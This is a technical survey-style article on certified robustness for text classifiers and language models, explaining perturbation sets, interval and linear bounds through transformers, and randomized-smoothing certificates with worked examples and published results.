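# Certified robustness guarantees for language models and text classifiers

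## What a robustness certificate for text says

A robustness certificate for text is a proof that a model's decision stays the same for every altered version of an input in a stated set. The set might contain every text that can be made by replacing words in a film review with near-synonyms, or every version of a news headline with up to two typos. Researchers sought such proofs because small changes in wording can change a text model's decision. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". A network trained in the ordinary way labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

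A text classifier splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, typically a list of hundreds of numbers. It passes the sequence of embeddings through layers of arithmetic that produce one score per label, and the label with the highest score is its decision. A language model works in much the same way, except that its last layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Because the result is text rather than a single label, anyone certifying a language model must first define what counts as its decision. The usual choice is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a safety filter (a classifier that labels prompts harmful or safe) labels a given prompt harmful.

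### The set and the statement

Write x for the original text, f(x) for the model's decision on it, and B(x) for the perturbation set, the collection of altered texts that the guarantee covers. Security researchers also call B(x) the threat model. A certificate at x establishes that

for all x′ in B(x), f(x′) = f(x).

A certificate covers only the texts in B(x), a set the researcher chooses. Jia and colleagues list the permitted words for each position in the text, always including the original word, and let B(x) contain every text formed by taking one word from each list. If the text is "a fine film" and the lists are {a}, {fine, good, nice} and {film, movie}, then B(x) has 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 members. A certificate for those six texts does not cover "a great film", however harmless that change looks, because "great" is not on the list for the second position.

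Most published perturbation sets for text belong to one of these families:

- Word swaps: any word may give way to another from its own short list, usually of near-synonyms.
- Character edits: an attacker may insert, delete or replace up to a fixed number of characters.
- Added tokens: an attacker may attach up to a fixed number of tokens to a prompt, most often at the end.
- Regions of embeddings: the set contains all points near the embeddings of the original text, whether or not any real text lies there.

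Much of the underlying mathematics came from image recognition, where B(x) is normally a ball containing all images whose pixel values lie within a small distance r of the original. Images of the same size have the same number of brightness values, so one can be subtracted from another, and for small enough r nobody can see the change. Text has no direct counterpart. There is no word one hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine", and two sentences of different lengths cannot simply be subtracted. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives this difficulty with subtraction as the reason a whole class of fast image methods does not carry over to text.

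Counting edits gives a kind of distance between texts, but a small number of edits can still change the meaning substantially. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of the text encoder in a model that matches pictures with captions, describes cases in which changing one character produced a different word and led an image generator to draw a different object. A certificate can instead cover a ball around the text's embeddings, where distance can be measured by subtraction, but real edits may fall outside that ball. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) report in *AdaptDel* that certificates based on adding noise and reordering in embedding space typically do not cover even one edit. Whether "same meaning" can be defined as a formal set is a separate and harder problem.

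The text a defender receives may already be altered, so the defender needs a proof that starts from the received text and covers the unknown original. If B(x) is symmetric, as with "replace up to two words with anything", the same proof works in both directions. But if an attacker may have inserted three tokens, the original may be shorter than the received text, so the defender must certify the received text against deletions, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*.

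### Why nobody checks every variant

Running the model on every member of B(x) would prove the statement, but this is practical only for small sets, such as the one with six variants. The size of a word-swap set is the product of the lengths of the lists, so a review with 100 replaceable words and one alternative for each has 2^100 variants, about 10^30. Jia and colleagues used up to eight alternatives per word on IMDB film reviews. The median review had 10^31 variants and the largest count was 10^271. At a billion variants a second, checking the median review would take about 300 trillion years.

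Enumeration becomes feasible when an attacker may change only a few words. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any fixed number of swaps, the work grows only as a power of the text's length. A 200-word review with eight alternatives for each word has about 1.3 million variants with up to two swaps, which is slow but possible to check. With up to five swaps it has about 8 × 10^13, far too many to run through a large model. Brute force therefore works only for the smallest budgets, and beyond those a certificate needs an argument that covers all the variants at once. Some methods compute limits on the scores that any variant could produce, and others take a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the text.

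### Attacks from above, proofs from below

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which it is right for every member of B(x). Researchers usually can't compute this number, so they bound it from above and below. Attack accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model stays right under the attacks tried, is an upper bound because those attacks may have missed a variant that the model gets wrong. Certified accuracy is the share on which the model is right and a certificate holds. It is a lower bound because the certification method may fail to prove that a robust input is robust.

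In an invented example, a model correctly labels 90 of 100 film reviews as written. An attack program searches for a label-changing variant of each of the 90 and succeeds on 18, which leaves an attack accuracy of 72%. Of the remaining 72 reviews, 60 can be certified, so certified accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy is therefore between 60% and 72%. The other 12 reviews are undecided because no one has found a label-changing variant or proved that none exists. If a better search then breaks four of the 12 and a tighter proof covers five more, the range narrows to 65% to 68%.

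The bracket can be very tight or nearly useless, and Jia and colleagues report both cases on the same 1,000 IMDB reviews. A network they trained with certification in mind had an attack accuracy of 75.0% and a certified accuracy of 74.2%, a difference of eight reviews. A network of the same type, trained instead on extra copies of the reviews with randomly swapped words, had an attack accuracy of 35.2% and a certified accuracy of 0.3%.

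A narrow gap is easy to interpret, but a wide one can mean that the attack was weak or that the proof was loose, and Jia and colleagues allow for both. A loose proof probably explains much of their 35-point gap. None of the networks they trained without regard to certification got above 3.5% certified accuracy on these reviews. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness mostly for images, found the same pattern across many methods, with a network trained for one kind of proof usually doing badly under another. Still, we can't tell from the two numbers alone how robust the second network was.

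*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a weak attack making language models look more robust than they probably are. The researchers ran a strong automated attack against several defences. Measured robustness fell to zero or very near it for deterministic defences, but stayed above 60% for defences that randomly altered the prompt before the model processed it, even though the attacker could add 20 tokens. Chen and colleagues think true robustness is low in the second case too, because 20 freely chosen tokens are enough to change what a request means. They conclude that the randomness hampered the search, so the attack missed bad inputs. Their certificates give a much more modest lower bound on robustness, covering an average of 2.02 changed tokens for a safety filter built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

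That last figure is an average certified radius. An input's certified radius is the largest number of edits for which the certificate holds, and papers report it as often as certified accuracy. It is also a lower limit, so a radius of 2 does not show that three edits would change the model's prediction.

### How strong the guarantee is

Two certificates with the same B(x) can establish very different things, and the terms for these differences are easy to confuse.

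A certification procedure is *sound* if it never certifies an input that has a bad variant. It is *complete* if it declines to certify only when a bad variant exists. Soundness makes a certificate a proof, but it doesn't make a procedure useful, since a procedure that declines every input is also sound. Checking every variant is both sound and complete. Most usable methods are sound but incomplete because complete checking takes too much computation, so a refusal to certify is not evidence that anybody can fool the model. Li and colleagues note that complete checking of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty in general, because unless P = NP, no fast method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius for every network.

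A *deterministic* certificate is always sound. The method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues produces certificates of this kind. On AG News, a collection of news items sorted into four topics, it certified 38.80% of texts against any one character edit and 13.93% against any two. A *probabilistic* certificate relies on random sampling, so an unrepresentative sample can make it wrong. The error rate α is the maximum probability that the procedure certifies an input that has a bad variant. With α = 0.001, running the procedure on 1,000 such inputs would produce at most one false certificate on average.

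The 99.9% here is the confidence that the sampling went well, and a probabilistic certificate still covers every member of B(x). Saying that 99.9% of the variants are safe would be a far weaker claim. Yang and colleagues measured this weaker property for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. By choosing swaps carefully, they could change its label on more than 89% of the IMDB reviews they attacked, altering about 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of the regions they examined, the model kept the right label on over nine in ten randomly chosen variants, so bad variants were rare but easy to find. By the formula they use, 738 random samples are enough to estimate the share of good variants to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the set. But if one variant in a thousand is bad, a set of 10^31 still contains 10^28 bad ones. The share of good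 variants is therefore the right measure for random noise, but only a guarantee about every variant helps against an attacker who can choose which one to use.

Certificates also differ in which inputs they cover. The ones described so far are *pointwise*, meaning that each applies to one input, and a user who wants a certificate for a new text must run the procedure on that text. Sampling-based certificates can take 2,000 runs of the model per input. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the certification step to a single run, but their guarantee is only *marginal*, meaning that it applies to the average over future inputs. At most a share α of those inputs, 5% by default, will be approved even though an alteration has changed the decision. On AG News with one inserted token, their method approved 70.7% of texts, compared with 89.3% for the certificate that uses many runs, and the measured risk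 was 4.5%.

Both guarantees contain an α, but it limits errors in different ways. A pointwise probabilistic certificate keeps the chance of error small for each input, including one that an attacker has singled out. Under a marginal guarantee, the errors may all fall on one topic or style of writing, and the guarantee no longer holds if the unaltered texts stop resembling those used to set up the method. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the marginal guarantee for jobs that tolerate some error, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the more computationally demanding check. It would not suit a safety filter, because attackers can choose the topic.

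Finally, a stable decision can be wrong. A filter that labels every prompt safe satisfies the statement for any B(x), yet lets every harmful prompt through. Some papers include correctness in the condition. *S-GBT* (2026), which covers word swaps, requires f(x′) = f(x) = y, where y is the true label. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave correctness out of the condition and report two figures instead. At a distance of one token, their more compute-intensive certificate held for 89.3% of the AG News texts, made up of 84.7% that the model classified correctly and 4.6% that it classified wrongly.

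Stability can even cause errors if B(x) is too large. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took certified image classifiers and made small changes, within the certified set, that led human labellers to put the images in a different class. The classifiers kept their original labels, as the proofs required, and were therefore wrong. The same can happen with text, since one "not" can reverse a review. For safety filters, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, observe that changing one or two tokens of an unsafe prompt is often enough to switch the decision to safe, which they attribute to the nature of such prompts. If the altered prompt really is harmless, a filter that kept its "harmful" label would be mistaken,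 and a certified radius large enough to include that prompt would guarantee the mistake.

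## Word substitutions and interval bounds

Near-synonym swaps were among the first text changes that researchers trained neural networks to provably withstand. In 2019, Jia and colleagues did this with interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition that computes lower and upper bounds for every number inside a network. It worked well on small networks, but transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have been much harder to certify.

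### Which words may replace which

S(x,i) is the list of permitted words at position i of a text x. An attacker may swap every word at once, and a swap at one position does not affect the options at another.

Jia and colleagues adapted their lists from an attack that Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. For each word, the attack took the eight nearest neighbours among "counter-fitted" word vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart, and dropped any that were too far away. Standard vectors would have been a poor choice because they place words from similar contexts close together, including opposites such as "good" and "bad". A language model then filtered out swaps that made the text much less probable.

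The 2018 attack made its swaps one at a time and recomputed the options after each, so one swap could allow or forbid another, and a word could change several times and drift from its original meaning. This makes the set of texts the attack can reach hard to specify. Jia and colleagues therefore computed every list of allowed swaps from the original text and permitted one swap per position. In their version of the language-model check, a swap stays on the list if it lowers the log-probability of the surrounding passage, six words on each side, by no more than 5, so the altered passage can be up to about 150 times less probable than the original.

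Before the network processed the IMDB reviews, the researchers also deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors. Those words have no substitutes, so a network could otherwise reach a high certified accuracy by relying on them alone.

One can guarantee robustness to these swaps without computing any bounds by giving each word the same vector as its neighbours, so that no swap changes the network's input. But those neighbours must also share vectors with their own neighbours, which can make the groups very large. Jia and colleagues found that this would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, report that a classifier built on such groups still gets 71.3% of IMDB reviews right, with or without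 an attack, a baseline that more sophisticated certificates should beat.

### From a list of words to a limit on the score

Interval bound propagation starts by replacing each list with a box. For position i and coordinate j of the word vectors, take the smallest and the largest value of that coordinate among the words in S(x,i):

lower limit = min of v(w)_j over all w in S(x,i), upper limit = max of v(w)_j over all w in S(x,i),

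where v(w) is the vector of word w. The box contains the vector of every permitted word, along with many points that belong to no word. The method then pushes the limits through the network one operation at a time, with a rule for each type of operation:

- Linear step, z = a·x + b. For the upper limit, multiply positive weights by the upper limits of their inputs and negative weights by the lower limits. For the lower limit, do the reverse.
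- Monotone function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Apply the function to both ends, so [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3].
- Product of two varying numbers. Multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results. For [−1, 2] times [3, 4] these are −4 and 8.
- Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by dividing each e^score by the total. A weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. With two scores that each lie in [0, 1], the largest possible weight is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

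If the inputs to a step lie within their intervals, the output lies within the interval that the rule produces. The intervals at the last layer therefore contain the scores of every text in the perturbation set. With two labels and a single score, a certificate requires the whole interval to lie on the correct side of zero. With more labels, the prediction is certified if the lower limit for the correct label exceeds the upper limit for every other label. Computing the intervals takes little more work than one ordinary run of the network with two limits in place of each value.

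A made-up classifier shows where the method loses precision. It adds up 2x − y over the words in a text and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. The input is "great film", where "great" may become "good" or "fine", and "film" may become "movie".

| Word | Vector (x, y) | 2x − y |
|---|---|---|
| great | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.6 |
| good | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| fine | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| film | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 |
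| movie | (0.0, 0.2) | −0.2 |

"Great film" scores 1.5. The lowest-scoring of the six possible texts, "fine movie", scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the classifier labels all six positive and is robust here.

Interval bounds cannot certify this example because the lower limit they give is below zero. For the first word, x lies in [0.3, 0.9] and y in [0.1, 0.4], so the lower limit of 2x − y is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For the second, x lies in [0, 0.1] and y in [0.2, 0.3], so the lower limit is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The total is −0.1.

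The missing 0.4 comes from corners of the boxes that don't match any word. The first box has a corner at (0.3, 0.4), which combines the x of "fine" with the y of "good" and accounts for 0.3. The second box has a corner at (0.0, 0.3), which takes one coordinate from "movie" and the other from "film" and accounts for the remaining 0.1. The problem gets worse with more coordinates. Two words that differ in all 300 coordinates of a typical word vector span a box with 2^300 corners, only two of which are words. Dong and colleagues point out that the unnecessary volume can grow exponentially with the dimension, and they replace the box with the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the permitted vectors. For "great", "good" and "fine" the hull is a triangle whose corners are the words themselves. A linear score reaches its minimum over a triangle at one of the corners, so the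 hull would give exactly 0.3. However, their method searches the hull for damaging points to train on and doesn't produce certificates.

Jia and colleagues kept the box but changed the word vectors. Suppose the toy network computes 2x − y for each word separately before forming a box. The first word then has the interval [0.5, 1.6] and the second [−0.2, −0.1]. The lower limits add up to 0.3, which is the exact minimum, so the text is certified. The classifier is the same, but the intervals begin later in the computation. This is always possible while the network processes words one at a time, because each word's list of substitutes is short enough to run in full. Intervals become necessary only once the network combines words.

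In the real networks, the corresponding step is a trained linear layer followed by a ReLU, applied to each pre-trained word vector before the box is drawn. With this step, a convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on the development reviews. The best result without it, or with the box drawn before it, was 52.2%.

### Training on the upper limit

Better word vectors are not enough if the later layers stretch the intervals. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the whole network to keep its own bounds tight. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. Interval bounds yield an upper limit on that loss over the entire perturbation set, and the training objective mixes the two:

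(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper limit on the loss over B(x).

Training on IMDB used κ = 0.8, which put most of the weight on the worst-case loss. Early in training, the upper bound on that loss is too loose to give much useful guidance, so training began with each box shrunk to the original word's vector and gradually enlarged it to full size. Starting at full size lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by about five points. Each pass over the training data took two to four times as long as usual.

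They tested several small networks on IMDB and SNLI. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI the attacker could change only the second sentence. The table gives attack accuracy, then certified accuracy, as percentages of test examples.

| Task and network | Normal training | Training on the bound |
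|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.9 / 0.1 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention network | 40.3 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The normally trained convolutional network is fragile on these reviews. Its robust accuracy is at most 7.9%, so even a better proof could not certify more than that. After training on the bound, attack accuracy and certified accuracy differ by at most 2.3 points for all five networks. The LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state, does worst on IMDB. Jia and colleagues suspect that looseness builds up over its long chain of computations. They also trained an LSTM on a toy task, in which it had to remember the first of up to ten words while an attacker could change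 all the words in between. It reached 100% certified accuracy, which shows that bounds can stay tight over a long chain, at least on an easy problem.

The certificates are also quick to compute. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the attack program on them took more than three hours.

Training with interval bounds lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%. The network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, which is below the normal network's accuracy on reviews it had never processed, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Its guaranteed accuracy was 74.2%, modestly higher than the grouping baseline's 71.3%, and grouping also covers swaps that the language-model check would exclude. Most of the benefit of interval bounds over this crude method is on unaltered reviews, where accuracy is 81% rather than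 71.3%.

The guarantee covers only texts that pass the language-model check, but an actual attacker has no reason to run that check. Dong and colleagues attacked the same type of network, trained in the same way, with a program that was free to use swaps the check would have rejected. Accuracy fell to 69.5%, almost five points below the certified figure. Their own convolutional network, trained on points from the convex hull, kept 76.2% accuracy under the same attack. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and nobody has a matching lower bound.

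In principle, this method can handle typos as well as word substitutions by listing the misspelled forms of each word, though a word has many more misspellings than synonyms. It does not handle insertions and deletions, because they shift every later word to a new position.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

A transformer is a stack of layers, and the main component of each is a set of attention heads. For every position in the text, a head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the query at one position by the key at each position to get a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The output at each position therefore depends on every word in the text.

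A convolutional network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but an attention head multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, all of which can vary when words change. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first method for verifying transformers, identifies these products as a main difficulty.

A two-word example shows how loose the bounds can be. Suppose both scores may lie anywhere in [0, 1] and both values are exactly 5. The output is a weighted average of the two values, so it is always 5. The interval rules give each weight the range 0.27 to 0.73, multiply each range by 5 and add the results, which gives an output range of 2.7 to 7.3. This range is too wide because the rules bound each weight separately and ignore the fact that the weights must sum to 1.

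The error then grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a minimal example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each output lies in [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds them, the result is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. Over many such layers, the excess width can grow exponentially. In one experiment on small image classifiers, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with plain intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. The lower bounds on the output changed by less than a millionth in the shallowest network, by 5.6 in one twice as deep, and by 792 in one three times as deep.

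### Lines, planes and zonotopes

A tighter method, called linear relaxation, bounds each quantity in the network with two linear functions of the input, whereas interval propagation uses two numbers. One function is never above the true value, and the other is never below it. In the example just given, y₁ and y₂ are linear, so when the method adds their formulas, the x₂ terms cancel and the answer is exact.

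Products need an approximation. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y,

and the right-hand side is linear in x and y, so it describes a plane that lies below the curved surface xy. A similar argument with the upper limit of y gives a plane above it. Shi and colleagues use this pair of planes for the query-key products and for the weighted average.

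The error of the lower plane is exactly (x − l_x)(y − l_y), so at worst it equals the width of x's interval times the width of y's. If both widths double, the worst error quadruples. This makes attention hard to bound tightly in deep networks, because loose bounds from one layer widen the intervals that enter the next, and the planes there fit worse.

Most work on transformers measures robustness by how far the word vectors can move without changing the label, rather than by lists of synonyms. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) defines the maximal safe radius as the largest ε for which the label stays the same at every point within distance ε of the original vectors, when only chosen words may move. A proof that succeeds at some ε gives a lower bound on this radius, and any substitution of a real word that changes the label gives an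 upper bound. A program can try the whole vocabulary at one position. With several positions the combinations multiply, but a tree search of the kind used in game-playing programs can look for nearby label-changing texts without trying them all. Exact answers are rare, though Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, notes that mixed-integer programming can find the true worst case for a variant of attention that replaces softmax with a simpler function.

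Shi and colleagues computed both bounds for small transformers they had trained on Yelp reviews. They used ten correctly classified test sentences and moved one word at a time. The table shows average distances.

| Layers | Nearest label-changing word | Radius proved by linear relaxation | Radius proved by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 0.00031 |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 |
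| 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 0.00000000071 |

As layers are added, the distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changes, while the proved radius falls to about a seventh of its initial value. This strongly suggests that the proof is getting looser rather than the networks more fragile. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a ball of vectors also contains points that are not words, and some of them may change the label at a shorter distance. On SST, a collection of shorter film-review sentences, the proved radius fell less steeply, from 69% of the upper bound with one layer to 29% with three.

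The very poor results in the interval column come from transformers with ordinary training, so they are not a fair test of interval bounds as Jia and colleagues used them. The attention network in the SNLI experiment was trained on its bound and reached 72.4% certified accuracy with plain intervals. However, it used attention only once and lacked a transformer's stack of layers.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) represents sets of values as zonotopes. In a zonotope, each number is a centre plus fixed multiples of shared unknowns, for example 3 + 2e₁ − e₂ with e₁ and e₂ between −1 and 1. Because different numbers share the same unknowns, their errors can cancel when a layer adds them. The method also constrains a group of unknowns to a ball, so that the zonotope matches the round regions that a distance limit produces. The paper reports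 average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method.

They also returned to synonyms, producing the first transformer certificates for long sequences in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking every variant by enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. A factor that small means these sequences had far fewer variants than the 10^31 of a median IMDB review.

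### Where the remaining error comes from

Shi's group and Bonaert's group both split softmax into simpler functions (exponentials, a reciprocal and a product) and bounded each separately, which ignores that the same scores appear in both the numerator and the denominator. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds softmax as a single function of all its inputs. Its certified radii are up to 3.24 times larger than those of Shi's group, with similar running time. It also certifies robustness to changes in three or more words at once, whereas earlier work mostly stopped at two.

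*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest bound on softmax possible from separate intervals for the scores. The worst case is always at a corner of the box of scores, and after sorting, the number of corners to check grows only linearly with sequence length. In the two-word example above, this method would return exactly 5. A tighter bound would need information that the intervals leave out, such as how the scores move together or how they relate to the values. The paper tests the method on image classifiers.

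Ataei's analysis places the real difficulty in the query-key product. If the words may move within boxes and the query varies too, finding a head's worst case is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. With a fixed query it is easy. It is also easy for a list of permitted words, which is the synonym problem. To see why, fix the choice of word at the query position. Let s_j be the score of the word at position j and h_j the value it contributes. The output is the sum of e^(s_j)·h_j divided by the sum of e^(s_j), and it exceeds a number t exactly when

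the sum over j of e^(s_j)·(h_j − t) is greater than zero.

Each term depends on the word at only one position, so one can choose the most damaging word at each position separately and repeat this for every word allowed at the query position.

This works for one head that reads the words directly. After the first layer, the vector at each position mixes information from the whole text, so the word choices can no longer be considered separately. Ataei proves that bounding one operation at a time then gives unavoidably loose bounds, because it adds up the worst case of every operation even when no single input produces them all. On the heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads, treating each head as one problem gave bounds typically four to twenty times tighter than linear relaxation. These bounds apply to single heads and do not certify the whole model.

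For whole networks, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) still use planes but choose them better in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The lower plane that Shi and colleagues use touches the surface xy along the edges where x or y is at its lower limit. Another valid plane touches it where x or y is at its upper limit, and any weighted average of the two is also valid. Liu and colleagues use an optimiser to choose the weight for each product in the network. They ran 1,400 verification tasks, each with one altered word, on transformers of one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. The gain was negligible with one layer, but with six the certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe transformer verification as "still at a very early stage".

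### The largest language model verified this way

GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, appears to be the largest language model certified by bounding the whole network. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,400 times as many. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a relative of the zonotope to check whether GPT-2's most probable next token stays the same throughout a small region around a prompt's embeddings. The method compares that token directly with the most probable alternatives, then applies a cruder bound to the rest of the 50,257-token vocabulary. The paper tests 50 samples for each region size. In one setting, half of the samples passed the direct comparison and failed only because of the cruder bound. The regions are small and are not lists of synonyms, so this is a weaker kind of guarantee than the one Jia and colleagues proved for much smaller networks.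 The same paper also verifies a complete sentiment classifier, BERT-tiny, which has only two layers and 4.4 million parameters.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also works at the scale of GPT-2, but it replaces one mechanism inside the model, which handles quotation marks, with a short symbolic program. It then proves properties of the modified model over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states explicitly that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

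Memory partly limits the use of linear relaxation on larger networks, because the method has to hold the network's weights and the coefficients of all its linear formulas, normally on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split this load between two processors. One version nearly halved the peak memory but loosened the bounds in deeper networks. Another cut the peak by 34% to 39% and left the bounds identical. More processors could allow larger networks, but the bounds would still loosen with every layer. A majority vote over inputs with randomly altered words avoids both problems because it needs only the model's outputs.

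## Majority votes over randomly altered words

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier (the smoothed classifier) around an existing one (the base classifier). To label a text, the smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many randomly altered copies of the text and returns the label with the most votes. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier on its own may still change its label after a single word swap.

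Let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier gives the label c to a randomly altered copy of x. If the alterations are strong enough, most copies of x could equally have come from an attacker's version x′. The base classifier always gives the same copy the same label, so p_c(x) and p_c(x′) can differ only because of copies that the two texts do not share. This limits how much any p_c can shift, and the limit depends only on how the program alters texts.

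The proof needs only a count of the labels the model outputs, so it works even when researchers can access the model only through a paid interface. But certifying one text takes thousands of model runs, and the base classifier usually needs training on altered copies of texts because it has to classify badly damaged text.

### Random synonyms from a table

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applied the idea to word swaps, with an attacker who may replace every word at once with a listed synonym. Each word has one list of synonyms the attacker may use and a second, normally longer, list of possible random replacements. To build the second list, *SAFER* follows chains of synonyms outward from the word and keeps the 100 most similar words it reaches. The program then replaces every word in the text with a random draw from its second list.

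Suppose the attacker swaps one word for a synonym, and the two words' lists of 100 have 95 entries in common. At that position, 95% of the draws could have come from either text, so no vote share can shift by more than 5 points. For several swaps the overlaps multiply:

q = 1 − (product of the overlaps of the swapped words).

The winning class can lose up to q of the vote and the runner-up can gain up to q, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2q. If ten words are swapped and the overlap for each is 95%, q is 0.40 and the lead must exceed 80 points. With fourteen swaps, q exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified because the required lead is more than 100 points.

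A film review has far more than fourteen replaceable words, so the method can work only if most overlaps are perfect, and many are. If the chains of synonyms from a word reach 100 words or fewer, every word in that group has the same list, so swapping one for another has no effect. The method is therefore the grouping baseline from the previous section, with partial overlap for groups too large to merge.

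Longer word lists increased the share of correct answers that could be certified but lowered accuracy on unaltered text. With lists of 20 words, a convolutional network got 88.5% of unaltered IMDB reviews right but had a certified accuracy of only 65.6%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000, nearly every correct answer was certified, but accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%.

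On the same synonym table, the interval-bound method of Jia and colleagues reached 79.7%, so SAFER's gain on small networks was slight. Its larger benefit was that it also worked on BERT, which interval bounds could not handle, and certified 87.35% of reviews there. An undefended BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under attack. Ye and colleagues also prove that vote shares alone cannot give a tighter bound, because for any pair of shares, some base classifier produces them and then loses the full q under attack.

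### Hiding most of the words

SAFER's guarantee doesn't cover words outside its table. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, consider it unrealistic to assume the table is known, since attack programs may use up to 50 neighbours per word, take replacements from a language model, or misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, needs no table. It replaces a fixed share of the words in each copy with a mask symbol, and the base classifier labels the copy from the remaining words. Levine and Feizi had done the same with image pixels in 2020. For more than half of a set of handwritten digits, they certified the label against any change to 8 of the 784 pixels.

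Say the text has n words, the program keeps k of them at random, and the attacker has altered r words without adding or removing any. Let C(a,b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. Of the C(n,k) ways to choose the visible words, C(n−r,k) avoid every altered word. In those copies the original and the altered text look identical, so the votes are identical too. In all the others at least one altered word is visible, and in the worst case every one of them changes its vote. The largest possible shift is therefore

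D = 1 − C(n−r,k)/C(n,k), so that p_c(x′) ≥ p_c(x) − D.

With two labels, the decision holds if the winning label's share of the votes exceeds 1/2 + D. This condition is also sufficient with more labels, because a label with over half the votes always wins.

If an attacker alters two words in a 50-word text with five visible words, both altered words are hidden with probability (45/50) × (44/49) = 0.81, so D = 0.19.

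| Altered words | Largest shift D | Winning share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 99% |
| 7 | 0.55 | impossible |

If the program keeps 25 of the 50 words, each word is visible in half of the copies. D is then 0.5 for a single altered word, so even a unanimous vote does not exceed 1/2 + D.

The ceiling depends mainly on the fraction of words that stay visible. A 500-word review with 50 visible words also has a ceiling of six altered words. If a classifier could work with only five visible words out of the 500, the ceiling would be 64.

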